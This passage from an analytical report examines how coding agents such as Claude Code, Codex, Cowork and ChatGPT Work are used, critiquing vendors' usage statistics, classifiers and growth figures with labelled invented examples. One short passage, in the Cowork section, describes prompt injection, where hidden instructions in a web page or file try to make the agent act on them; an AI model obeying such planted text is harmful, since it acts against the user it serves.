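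These percentages measure reach, the share of users who do a kind of work at least once a week, but they are easily mistaken for shares of the work itself. Help Net Security writes that engineering operations "cover 47 percent of weekly use", which, with code implementation at 46%, would leave only 7% for everything else. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), a short statement OpenAI released with the report, goes further than the company's own figures when it says that knowledge workers "primarily use Codex to create reports, spreadsheets, presentations, contracts" and similar products. The 72% figure shows that most of them do so at least once a week, but not that this makes up most of their use.

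### Growth of 110% in a week

In the same report, knowledge workers' data analysis tasks were growing by 110% week over week, research by 37% and knowledge artifacts by 36%. Their work with PDFs and spreadsheets grew by more than 50%. OpenAI also found growth above 40% in drafting messages, designing products, making sense of contracts and regulations, and hiring.

A rise of 110% could be from 100 requests to 210 or from 100,000 to 210,000, and OpenAI doesn't give the amounts. OpenAI also doesn't specify which weeks it compared or, for most of the rates, whether it counted users, requests or tokens. Growth couldn't continue at this pace for long, since ten weeks of it would multiply the starting amount by nearly 1,700. A product release could cause a short burst. Johnston and colleagues mark an app update for knowledge work on their chart of user growth, along with the launches of the Mac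 and Windows apps.

Most of the data analysis was data labelling, which was also the fastest-growing task. Labelling means attaching categories or notes to data, such as marking each of 10,000 customer comments as a complaint, a question or praise. It tends to come in large batches, so if growth is measured in requests or tokens, a modest number of people with big files could double the measured amount of labelling in a week. The growth rate would then be weak evidence about the charts and statistics that most readers associate with data analysis.

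Some of the growth must also come from new users. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than sixfold between the launch of the desktop app in February and early June, or roughly 12% a week. Knowledge workers, about a fifth of users, were joining more than three times as fast as developers. If that multiple applies to weekly growth rates, the number of knowledge workers rose by a little over 20% a week. That would account for most of the 36% growth in knowledge artifacts, with each user making only about a tenth more. Data analysis would still have grown by about 70% per user. This rough calculation uses rounded figures, but it suggests that the smaller growth rates mostly reflect new users and are weak evidence that existing users changed their habits.

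Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) advises readers to treat the weekly gains only as a sign of direction. The firm also sees OpenAI's report as an attempt to win attention back from Anthropic, especially from Cowork. That gives OpenAI a reason to emphasize its fastest-growing categories, whatever their size.

### How far the comparison with Claude Code goes

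Programming is the most common use of both products, and many people also use both to run and configure systems. Beyond that, the figures are hard to compare.

Anthropic's 13% is a share of all sessions, so someone with 100 sessions counts 100 times as much as someone with one. The main Codex chart gives each user equal weight. In the example with Ana and her colleagues, pooling all the requests gives a non-programming share of 9%, while averaging each user's share gives 25%. Light users of Codex probably devote a larger share of their requests to documents and research than heavy users do, since so many of the newcomers are not developers. If so, the published Codex mix makes non-programming work look more common than Anthropic's method would.

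The categories also differ. Anthropic's work modes have no category for web research, scheduling or clicking through a website, so a classifier has to put such sessions under another mode. A README requested during a building session counts as a document only in the Codex figures. Anthropic excluded code editors and automated use. Johnston and colleagues mention no such exclusions from their task shares, although they leave batch jobs out of their figures for running time.

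Anthropic also tracked the mix of work for seven months, whereas the Codex shares cover a single 28-day period. The Codex shares therefore can't show whether non-programming work is becoming a larger part of Codex use. The weekly growth rates can't show this either, because they cover only knowledge workers. If developers' requests for code grew just as fast, the overall mix would stay the same. Later figures would likely appear in Enterprise Signals, OpenAI's data series on agentic work in companies.

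## Are the people doing this programmers?

Programmers are still the largest group of users of both Claude Code and Codex. In Codex, between a quarter and two fifths of users mainly ask for something other than software. Neither company reports how much of the non-programming work comes from programmers, who could be doing most of it.

Anthropic uses a model to estimate each user's occupation, while OpenAI uses one to classify users by what they ask for most often. A lawyer who mostly asks for code can therefore count as a lawyer in Anthropic's data and a developer in OpenAI's.

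### Occupations in Claude Code

Anthropic's classifier reads each session and chooses one of the 23 major occupational groups that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses. It looks at the project notes that the agent loads at the start, the names and structure of the files, the user's vocabulary, and any documents the user mentions, such as court filings or a school curriculum. It may choose the software group only if something clearly shows that software or data work is the user's job. Coding in the session doesn't count as evidence, because nearly everyone in Claude Code would then look like a programmer.

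Classifying people by subject matter can also cause mistakes. A software engineer at a hospital works with clinical data and uses medical terms, so the classifier might put her in healthcare. Many engineers write software for other industries, so the method may overcount people who work outside software.

The classifier assigned an occupation in about 70% of sessions. If software jobs made up 60% of those sessions, for example, their share of all sessions could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, depending on the occupations in the other 30%.

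Anthropic ranks the groups without giving their shares. Computer and mathematical occupations, which include most software jobs, come first, followed by business and financial operations; arts, design and media; management; and the sciences. Without the shares, readers cannot tell whether the fastest-growing groups outside software (management, sales and legal) grew from 5% or from 0.5%.

The growth in management is especially hard to interpret. The government's management group includes people who run software teams, many of whom can program. Anthropic also acknowledges that its model may mistake some users for managers because of how they delegate. As agents take on longer jobs, more users may write like managers, which would make the group grow even if their jobs stayed the same.

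### Personas in Codex

OpenAI's classifier gives every request one of 38 labels, according to Johnston and colleagues. Twelve are for developers, 15 for general knowledge workers and 11 for personal use. Each user gets the persona that came up most often in the previous 30 days, and the latest request breaks a tie. A single request is enough to give a new user a persona.

Here is how the two methods would probably treat four users:

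| User | Anthropic's occupation | OpenAI's persona |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who mostly builds scripts to check contracts | Legal | Developer |
| Software engineer who only does her household budget | Software, or none if the files don't reveal her job | Personal |
| Accountant who reconciles invoices | Business and financial | General knowledge worker |
| Engineer who keeps servers running | Software | Developer |

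In OpenAI's figures, a "knowledge worker" is anyone who mostly asks for office work, whatever their job. The "developer" persona also covers more than programming. In organisational accounts, 11% of users are labelled as engineers who deploy software and keep it running, and much of their work belongs in the broad count.

Johnston and colleagues checked the personas against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. More than 90% of the engineers were classified as developers, and more than 90% of the sales staff were classified as knowledge workers. These two groups are easy to classify, and the researchers give no results for product managers, data scientists or designers, whose requests are more likely to mix code with other work.

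A 10% error rate would also distort the totals, because there are more developers than non-developers to mislabel. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of developers and 10% of non-developers, a true non-developer share of 25% would come out as 30%.

### A fifth of users, or more than a third?

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% (roughly a million people) were knowledge workers and more than 5% (at least 250,000) were personal users, so at least a quarter were not developers.

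OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), a product announcement from the same day, used the 20% as the figure for all non-developers, and so did The Next Web's *OpenAI is turning Codex from a coding tool into an enterprise work*. The Next Web article also linked the figure to "vibe coding", in which people without technical training build applications by describing them. But someone who mostly builds applications in Codex should get the developer persona, so the 20% would leave out many of the people the article described.

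Later in June, Johnston and colleagues published a chart of personas by type of account, which shows more non-developers. Adding up its rounded entries gives these totals:

| Persona | OpenAI, 2 June, all users | Organisational accounts | Individual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Under 75%, by subtraction | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| General knowledge worker | About 20% | 25.8% | 30.1% |
| Personal | More than 5% | 3.9% | 8.1% |
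| All non-developers | More than 25% | 29.7% | 38.2% |

The columns for the two account types add up to only about 97%, partly because the chart omits rarely used labels. It includes all the developer and knowledge-worker labels, so the omitted ones must be four personal labels: travel, shopping, local life, and health and fitness. Each covers less than 0.3% of users, so together they account for less than 1.2 of the missing three points. The rest is presumably rounding. The omitted users are all non-developers, so leaving them out can't have inflated the 30% and 38%.

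The mix of accounts can't explain the gap either. Any combination of the two account types would have between 30% and 38% non-developers, which is above the roughly 25% from 2 June. The chart leaves out OpenAI's own staff, but they are far too few to change a percentage of 5 million people.

The difference in dates probably explains part of the gap. The paper's data run to 11 June, and OpenAI said that use was growing more than three times as fast among knowledge workers as among developers, and more than four times as fast among personal users. If those multiples apply to weekly growth, and total use grew by about 12% a week, the non-developer share would have risen from 25% to about 29% in the nine days after 2 June. That is still slightly below the figure for either type of account, though OpenAI's data may already have been some weeks old on 2 June.

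The length of the period also matters. OpenAI's 5 million are weekly Codex users. If the persona chart covers four weeks, as the paper's growth chart does, it includes more occasional users, who are probably more often non-developers. Suppose 66 developers and 34 other people use Codex in a month. If 90% of the developers and 55% of the others use it in a particular week, non-developers make up 34% of the monthly users but 24% of that week's users.

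The narrow labels could also change some people's personas. A user might send four marketing requests and six software requests, two each for websites, servers and databases. She would be a developer if her requests were counted by the three broad personas, but marketing would be the most common of her narrow labels. The reverse could happen to someone whose office work is spread over many labels, so this effect may or may not help to explain the gap.

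Johnston and colleagues don't mention the 20% figure, and OpenAI's report of 2 June gives no sample or method. The chart in Johnston and colleagues' paper deserves more weight because its labels and rules are public. The 20% figure is also too low for all non-developers, since OpenAI's report lists personal users separately.

In the chart, the largest non-developer group in organisational accounts is product and project managers, at 7% of users. Many of them work alongside software teams. In individual accounts, the largest is students, teachers and academics, also at 7%. People in finance and accounting make up about 1% of users in both types of account, and people in legal and policy roles 0.6%.

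### Knowledge workers who ask for code

OpenAI's finding that 72% of knowledge workers produce documents, media or similar files each week is partly circular, because people get the knowledge-worker persona by asking for office work. A more informative finding is that 46% of them also have Codex implement code each week. Some of these requests may come from people who want a small tool for their own job. Separate classifiers assign the persona and the task, so a request for a campaign dashboard could have a marketing persona and still count as code.

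One of OpenAI's examples is Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University. He uses Codex to write scripts that update assignments, calendars and announcements in the university's course system, and he estimates that this saves him four or five hours a week. Inoue wants an up-to-date course page, so the work is non-programming even though it produces scripts. Another user, Luke Xing, had Codex build a desktop app that adjusts sound to compensate for hearing loss in his left ear. That is programming, although the purpose is personal. OpenAI chose both stories to promote Codex, so they show what is possible but not how common such uses are.

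*From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, a Financial Express article about the study by Wilmers and colleagues, describes a similar case at Anthropic, where a sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Coding-agent sessions among the company's non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, presumably per person.

Developers also use Codex to write documents, according to OpenAI, which doesn't say how many do. That number could matter more than the share of users who aren't developers. If 70 developers each used 10% of their requests for non-programming work, 30 other users each used 60%, and everyone sent the same number of requests, developers would account for 28% of the non-programming requests. If each developer sent five times as many requests as each of the others, they would account for 66%. Developers probably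 do use Codex more heavily, so they could make most of the non-programming requests even if each makes them only occasionally.

### Lawyers and recruiters

Job titles are better evidence of a user's occupation than the content of their requests. Johnston and colleagues had internal records of job functions for OpenAI's staff. For outside organisations, they selected firms with good job-title data and had a model sort the titles. In the median of these firms, they had titles for 84.2% of workers.

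They then measured Codex's share of the output tokens each profession generated in ChatGPT and Codex. Among OpenAI's engineers, that share was above half by January 2026, when it was close to zero in legal and recruiting. The legal and recruiting share reached about 20% in early April and about 75% within another month. By June, the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI generated more than 85% of their tokens in Codex, according to OpenAI's summary of the study.

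These percentages exaggerate how much of the lawyers' AI use moved to Codex, because an agent generates a lot of text while it works. If a lawyer gets 30 answers of 300 tokens each from ChatGPT and gives Codex one job that takes 27,000 tokens, Codex's share is 75%. A jump from 20% to 75% could therefore come from a few large jobs per person. The jump is still good evidence that people outside engineering adopted the agent quickly. It also coincided with the company's training sessions on Codex, so the product's improvement can't be the only cause.

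Outside OpenAI, the average data and analytics specialist generated 15.2% of their tokens in Codex, and the average legal user only 1.9%. But Codex produced 17.6% of all the tokens that legal users generated. Both legal figures can be true because a few people use Codex heavily and most don't use it at all. These invented numbers for 100 lawyers reproduce them:

| Group | Lawyers | Tokens per lawyer | Codex's share of each lawyer's tokens |
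|---|---|---|---|
| Use only ChatGPT | 98 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Use mostly Codex | 2 | 111,500 | 95% |

The average of the 100 individual shares is 1.9%, because 98 of them are zero. But the two Codex users generate 211,850 tokens with Codex, which is 17.6% of the 1,203,000 tokens that all the lawyers generate. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but Johnston and colleagues also attribute the low averages mainly to the small share of people who use Codex.

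### Why OpenAI's staff are not typical

Johnston and colleagues point out that outside organisations in mid-2026 resemble OpenAI in the second half of 2025, when its engineers had moved to agents but other departments lagged behind. This resemblance does not seem enough to conclude that law firms will move to agents in less than a year, because OpenAI's staff work under unusual conditions. They know the models well, management wants them to use Codex, and many of their tasks are close to the systems the company is building. They can also ask the people who make Codex for help.

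Unlimited use of the models is also expensive. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. Lawyers and recruiters surely use less than researchers, but few outside employers would let staff experiment without monitoring the cost.

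People at OpenAI also use Codex differently from people elsewhere. In the week before 11 June, about 89% of users at OpenAI had at least two tasks running at once at some point, compared with 33% of users in outside organisations. OpenAI's figures help show which professions can use a coding agent, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people in those professions elsewhere do so, or when they will.

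### Growth from almost nothing

According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold in individual accounts and 189-fold in organisational ones between August 2025 and early June 2026. The summary in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 137-fold rise as growth in usage, but the figure measures the number of users.

The starting numbers were very small. In August 2025, Codex had been out for less than four months, and its first release worked only from the command line. OpenAI has since launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts, so part of the growth comes from people who previously couldn't have used it or would have found it difficult.

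The researchers' method of assigning personas may also have made the starting numbers too small. They based each persona on the person's requests from the 30 days before 11 June 2026, so someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave up would have no persona and would presumably be missing from the August count. If 4,000 non-developers used Codex that month and 3,000 of them later quit, the chart would start from 1,000. A rise to 137,000 would then look like 137-fold growth, when the real growth was about 34-fold. The same problem affects developers, but it inflates the non-developers' growth more if they were quicker to give up.

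The number of non-developers using Codex inside OpenAI grew only 12-fold, although adoption there is by far the highest. The August number was therefore already about 8% of today's, and nearly all of the company's staff now use Codex. From that starting point, the number couldn't have grown 137-fold unless the company had hired a great many people.

Non-developers who use Codex are still rare in outside accounts. In the month studied, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, and about 38% of those who did were non-developers. Non-developers on Codex were therefore fewer than four in every 1,000 individual users. In organisations, 17.3% of users were on Codex and about 30% of those were non-developers, so they made up about one in 20 users.

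## What happens when the same kind of agent gets an office interface?

Claude Cowork uses much the same underlying system as Claude Code, but software development makes up less than 9% of its sessions. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 to let people use Claude Code's abilities without a terminal, and they mostly use it for reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. A good deal of non-programming work therefore now happens outside the products sold as coding agents, so a study of Claude Code or Codex alone would miss it.

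### The same agent in another tab

Cowork began as a tab in Claude's desktop app for Mac, next to the tabs for chat and Claude Code. At first, only subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). The user picks a folder and types a request, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out. Anthropic says Cowork shares "the very same foundations" as Claude Code and can take on many of the same tasks.

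Willison had Claude Code examine the Claude app, and it found that the app starts a virtual machine, a simulated Linux computer running inside the Mac. The agent works there with the folder the user has chosen, so it still has a shell but should not be able to reach the user's other files. Claude Code users can set up similar isolation themselves, but Cowork includes it by default.

An agent with an office interface can still write software if it has a shell. After Cowork listed Willison's unpublished blog drafts, he asked it for an animated page to encourage him to finish them, and it built a small piece of software, a web page with falling confetti.

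Users of the friendlier interface are also exposed to prompt injection, which they may struggle to notice. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Anthropic told users on its help page to monitor Claude for signs of this, which Willison thought unfair to ask of people who don't program. On the same page, Anthropic advised against giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents. That advice is hard to follow for anyone reconciling invoices, and Anthropic gives reconciling spreadsheets as an example of what people use Cowork for most.

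### What people do in Cowork

Anthropic sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026. A classifier put each session into one of 20 categories of work.

| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (deploying and running software) | 7% |
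| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales | 4% |
| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
| Education | 2.4% |
| Meetings, legal work and customer support | 3.9% together |
| Seven other categories | about 4% together |

Software development and DevOps add up to 15.7%. Even if the other seven categories were all programming, something like the strict count would be at least 80% for Cowork, and the broad count at least 87%. In Claude Code, the strict count had reached about 20% in April and the broad count about 41%.

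The categories don't match Claude Code's work modes, so comparing them one by one is risky. The invoice job would be data analysis in Claude Code but a business process in Cowork. The 5.8% for data analysis therefore doesn't mean that Cowork users rarely work with tables of numbers. Anthropic also sorted the sessions by the kind of work rather than by what they produced, so the classifier might well label an HR manager's request for a small app to track holiday requests as a business process.

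HR, finance and marketing don't have their own categories. Anthropic thinks much of that work ended up under business processes, which would help explain why that category makes up a third of all sessions.

Anthropic describes the two largest categories as "the work around the work", meaning tasks that many jobs involve but that are rarely anyone's main responsibility. The data can't show this, because the classifier did not record users' occupations. Reconciling spreadsheets is a side task for a head teacher but a bookkeeper's main job, just as drafting text is the core of a copywriter's work. The lack of occupation data also weakens Anthropic's claim that developers use Cowork mainly for the communication around their programming.

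Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, and says the sample somewhat underrepresents busy hours as a result. If people do more personal things in quiet hours, the study slightly understates office work. As an invented example, suppose a busy hour has 10,000 sessions, 90% of them for work, and a quiet hour has 2,500, 70% of them for work. Work makes up 86% of all these sessions, but it would make up only 80% of a sample of 2,000 from each hour.

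Because of the cap, the 1.2 million sessions also can't be used to measure how much people use Cowork or how fast that use is growing. They don't show a trend in the shares either, because Anthropic used only the three weeks after its labels shifted around 11 May. About 5% of the sessions were personal, including hobbies and companionship, but the share may be higher among people who pay for Claude themselves, since the sample covers organisations rather than individuals.

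The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* presents Cowork's low share of coding as confirmation that the interface shapes how people adopt AI. The interface may well do so, but the low share doesn't confirm it, because people can choose Claude Code to write programs and Cowork to write reports. The two products would therefore show very different mixes of work even if the interface had no effect on what anyone wanted done.

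### A smaller share of more work

This sorting can make the non-programming share of a coding agent fall while people delegate more non-programming work than before. Here is an invented example of a company that launches an office product between two counts:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programming sessions in the coding agent | 800 | 1,200 |
| Office sessions in the coding agent | 200 | 150 |
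| Office sessions in the new product | 0 | 450 |
| **Office share in the coding agent** | **20%** | **11%** |
| **Office share across both products** | **20%** | **33%** |

Office work has tripled, from 200 sessions to 600. Someone who could see only the coding agent's sessions would conclude that office work had shrunk, both in number of sessions and as a share.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code end in April 2026, so Cowork had little time to draw office work away from it. Cowork reached Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January and Windows on 10 February. The effect could be larger after April, when more people had access. If analysis and prose decline in Anthropic's next figures for Claude Code, that alone won't show that people have stopped giving such work to agents, because they may have moved it to Cowork.

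A combined share for both products would avoid the problem, but it requires session counts for each, which Anthropic hasn't published. With a strict count of about 20% in Claude Code and 84% in Cowork, the combined share would be 26% if Cowork had a tenth of all sessions and 52% if it had half.

Cowork has since stopped being a separate product for many users. Hale's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (2026) reports that it reached the web and phones in July, with an option to run in the cloud. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that Cowork was merging with chat on the Pro and Max plans. Enterprise plans followed on 23 October. Every conversation now begins as a chat. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) explains that when a task needs code or files, Claude continues in a cloud environment and returns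 the finished document.

The May study could identify a Cowork session by the product the user had opened. To repeat it for the merged product, Anthropic would have to decide which conversations count as agent work, perhaps by checking whether Claude ran any commands. If it counted every conversation, it would include recipes and medical questions. In the June 2026 Economic Index, personal use made up around 35% of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork together. A jump in personal use from 5% to near that level would reflect the merger, not a change in what people delegate to agents.

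### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released its own office agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* calls it a direct answer to Cowork. ChatGPT Work gathers information from a user's files and from apps such as email, Slack and Google Drive, and turns it into documents, spreadsheets, slides or web apps. It can spend hours on one project or repeat a job on a schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the product has "Codex technology built-in".

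At its developer conference in September, OpenAI said that the harness behind Codex also runs ChatGPT Work and Dots, its always-on personal agents, and that the harness is now open source, according to ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Codex therefore relates to ChatGPT Work much as Claude Code relates to Cowork.

Users still see ChatGPT Work and Codex as two products, although The Decoder treats Work as another name for Codex. The Codex app became part of the ChatGPT desktop app, where Codex keeps its own view and history. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommends Work for research, analysis and documents, and Codex for writing code, running tests and working with repositories. Both draw on the same usage allowance. Work can open files on the user's computer in the desktop app, with permission, but not on the web or on phones, where it runs in the cloud.

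So OpenAI is steering office work away from Codex, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Johnston and colleagues' figures end on 11 June, four weeks before the launch, so they describe Codex while it still handled both programming and office work. A later study of Codex alone could find less non-programming work for the reason given in the invented example.

Some usage figures exist for ChatGPT Work, but they only count people, and they combine it with Codex:

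| Date (2026) | Product | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Codex | More than 5 million |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million |
| 30 September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | More than 35 million |

The July total comes from The Next Web (2026), which describes it as a company estimate that does not count paying customers or the number of agents people ran. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the September total, along with 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole. Together, the two agents reached about 3% as many people as ChatGPT.

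The total grew 3.5-fold in ten weeks, and office users of ChatGPT Work may account for most of the increase, but the figures don't show how many people used each product. Some use of ChatGPT Work is also programming, since people build web apps with it. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything on ChatGPT Work like Anthropic's breakdown of Cowork sessions.

OpenAI said at the launch that more than a million people were using Codex "for work outside software development". This figure probably counts only the fifth of Codex's 5 million users whom OpenAI classes as knowledge workers. A count of everyone who used Codex for such work, including developers who sometimes ask for a document, should have been higher.

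The separation may not last at OpenAI either. Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said the company plans to merge the Chat and Work modes. Once that happens, a count of weekly Work users will depend on how OpenAI distinguishes a long chat from a short piece of agent work.

### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

Even complete session counts for every product would not be directly comparable, because sessions in different products involve different amounts of delegated work. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index compared sessions by rating how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translations rate low because the original text determines most of the output, while websites and presentations rate high because the user leaves many choices open.

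Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The difference averaged 0.37 points across all conversations and 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code.

Part of such a gap can arise because people ask for different things in different products. Anthropic separated this from how fully people delegate the same things. An invented example with only two kinds of output shows the idea:

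| | Chat and Cowork | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 50% of conversations, rated 2.0 | 40% of conversations, rated 2.2 |
| Websites | 50% of conversations, rated 3.0 | 60% of conversations, rated 3.3 |
| Average rating | 2.5 | 2.86 |

If Claude Code had the same half-and-half mix as chat and Cowork, its average would be 2.75. Fuller delegation of the same tasks therefore explains 0.25 of the 0.36-point gap, and the larger share of websites explains the other 0.11. Similarly, in Anthropic's real result, about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code, and the rest came from the mix of outputs.

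Blog posts are the clearest case. People ask for similar posts in both settings, but the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code.

The model could also explain part of the gap, since people may trust a stronger model with more. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of the Claude Code sessions but only 10% of the conversations in chat and Cowork. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a less capable line, the gap was still 0.26 points, about 70% of the overall difference. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

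However, the check doesn't separate the product's effect from differences among the people who choose it. Someone who opens Claude Code to write a blog post may already be used to handing over whole jobs, and might do the same in a chat window. Some of the one-prompt posts may also come from people who publish in bulk and don't want to discuss each draft. An experiment that randomly assigned the same people to different interfaces could distinguish these explanations.

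The comparison is also weaker evidence about Cowork than it may seem, because Anthropic combined Cowork with ordinary chat throughout, and chat probably dominates the combined figures. Personal use made up around 35% of weekday conversations in the combined data but only about 5% of Cowork sessions in the May study. If Cowork made up half of the combined total, about 65% of ordinary chats would have to be personal. This is only a rough check, because the two samples cover different users. Anthropic designed Cowork to work far more independently than chat, and an office worker who gives it a folder of receipts may leave as much to Claude as a programmer does in Claude Code.

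## Do surveys and independent records agree with the companies' figures?

Independent records and surveys support Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports that programming is the main use of coding agents, but they can't confirm how much the agents are used for other work. Outside researchers have mostly studied code repositories and code editors, where non-programming work such as invoicing rarely appears. The 2026 developer surveys mainly cover how often people use agents and how much code the agents write.

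### Sessions that developers published

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions that developers chose to make public, rather than company logs. These developers had installed an open-source tool from the company Entire, which saves each exchange with a coding agent alongside the resulting code. The researchers search GitHub for public projects with these records. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code and the rest from Codex and other agents.

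A model read each prompt without the surrounding conversation and assigned it one of eight intents. The last row of this table was calculated by subtraction.

| Intent | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Other | 31.5% |
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Manage versions of the code (git) | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug | 12.1% |
| Refactor, test or connect systems | about 13.5% together |

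At most 38% of the prompts asked the agent to write, change or test code. The other 62% or more include requests to read code or manage its versions, which are ordinary parts of a programmer's job, so that share does not measure non-programming work.

The 31.5% labelled "other" doesn't measure non-programming work either. A prompt like "yes, do the second one" doesn't show on its own whether the task is a bug fix or a letter, and the researchers' own example of an "other" prompt got that label because it lacked context. Some non-programming work would also fall under different labels, since the list has none for data analysis, documents or running systems. A request to explain last month's sales figures might count as "understand", and the script for the 200 invoices as "create". The published shares are compatible with a strict count for these users that is close to zero or well above Anthropic's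 13%.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on 68. The model they chose for labelling then matched the agreed human label on 76 of 100 prompts. That is a modest score, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports comparing its task labels with human ones.

Baumann and colleagues also grouped the English prompts by topic, which could have revealed office work. But they told the model that named the groups to look for the "general software engineering activity" the prompts had in common, so it might have given a software label even to a group of prompts about planning holidays. More than half of the prompts fitted no group.

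The agents' actions are better evidence. Of about 2 million tool calls, only 1.4% went to external tools that users had connected through a common standard called MCP, 1.6% were network commands in the shell, and 0.3% fetched web pages or searched the web. An agent that often handled someone's email, calendar or market research would probably use these channels more. Work on local documents is harder to spot because it looks like any other reading and editing of files.

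SWE-chat's results on programming fit OpenAI's fairly well. Bug fixing, repository management and questions about code were among the most common narrow labels in Codex, and the matching intents are near the top of SWE-chat's table.

### Why office work would be missing

People who want a public record of every AI-assisted change to a program are likely to be dedicated programmers. The collection method narrows the sample further, because Entire's tool ties sessions to commits, which are saved versions of a project. It therefore misses jobs done in an ordinary folder of PDFs and sessions where the user abandons all of the agent's output.

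Publication also keeps people from contributing office work. A bookkeeper who shared the invoice session would publish her suppliers' names and prices on the internet. The researchers remove personal details before they release the data, but by then the developer has already made the original public.

The sample is also uneven. About 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own repository, so one software company's habits have a large effect on the results. The mix of agents has also changed, and Claude Code supplied 85% of sessions in the April release.

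Nearly all of these biases should make office work rarer in SWE-chat. If someone relabelled SWE-chat by outcome, finding little office work would therefore be only weak evidence against the 13% figure, while finding a share of 13% or more would strongly support it.

### Code editors and repositories

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to study how the releases of two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, affected developers' habits. The 2026 study covers 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs. It found a significant increase in total AI use, which could come from any kind of work. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools, so the evidence is independent of those two companies, though not of the industry.

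His earlier study is more informative about tasks. Cursor presented it in *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) as research into how developers use its agent. LeadDev reported that nearly two in three of the first messages users sent to the agent asked it to implement code, while others asked it to explain errors, interpret code or draw up a plan. The first message usually sets the aim of the conversation, so it is sensible to classify. But all the categories LeadDev mentions concern software, so the remaining third can't be counted as non-programming work.

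More experienced programmers were more likely to ask for explanations and plans. If a growing share of requests don't ask for code, the reason could therefore be that skilled programmers are using the agent differently, rather than that people are giving it more office work. This is another reason to leave Anthropic's "understanding" and "planning" sessions out of the strict count.

Sarkar's result also supports the guess that the 13% would be lower if Anthropic had included Claude Code sessions in other companies' code editors.

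*Agentic Much?* (2026) tracks the adoption of dozens of coding agents across about 130,000 GitHub projects, a much wider record than any single vendor could get from its own logs. But it relies on the traces agents leave in a project, so it misses work that leaves none there, such as comparing mortgage offers.

Company records of code changes have the same gap. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), citing a technical note of August 2026, reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its change requests to agents. Uber also uses agents to analyse system alerts, work that would belong in the broad count. But the 70% is a share of proposed code changes, so it can't include an alert that an agent investigated and found harmless.

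### What the 2026 surveys ask

A survey could avoid these problems by asking people what they use agents for, but in 2026 survey organisers mostly asked developers about other things.

*Agents on a leash* (late April 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Asked "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", 59% said yes, including 37% who used them daily. In the site's 2025 survey, 31% said yes. The 2026 question covers non-programming work, but the answers record only how often people use agents, so they don't separate developers who have agents write status reports from those who have them write code.

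The breakdowns by job and industry are weak evidence that people use agents for non-programming work. Half of the senior executives used agents daily, but the percentages for executives could have come from a group of only 14 people. Daily use was also higher in financial technology (55%) than in software development (44%), but the respondents in financial technology may well be writing software for banks. The overall rise is uncertain too, because the share of respondents who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which would be odd if the two surveys had reached similar people.

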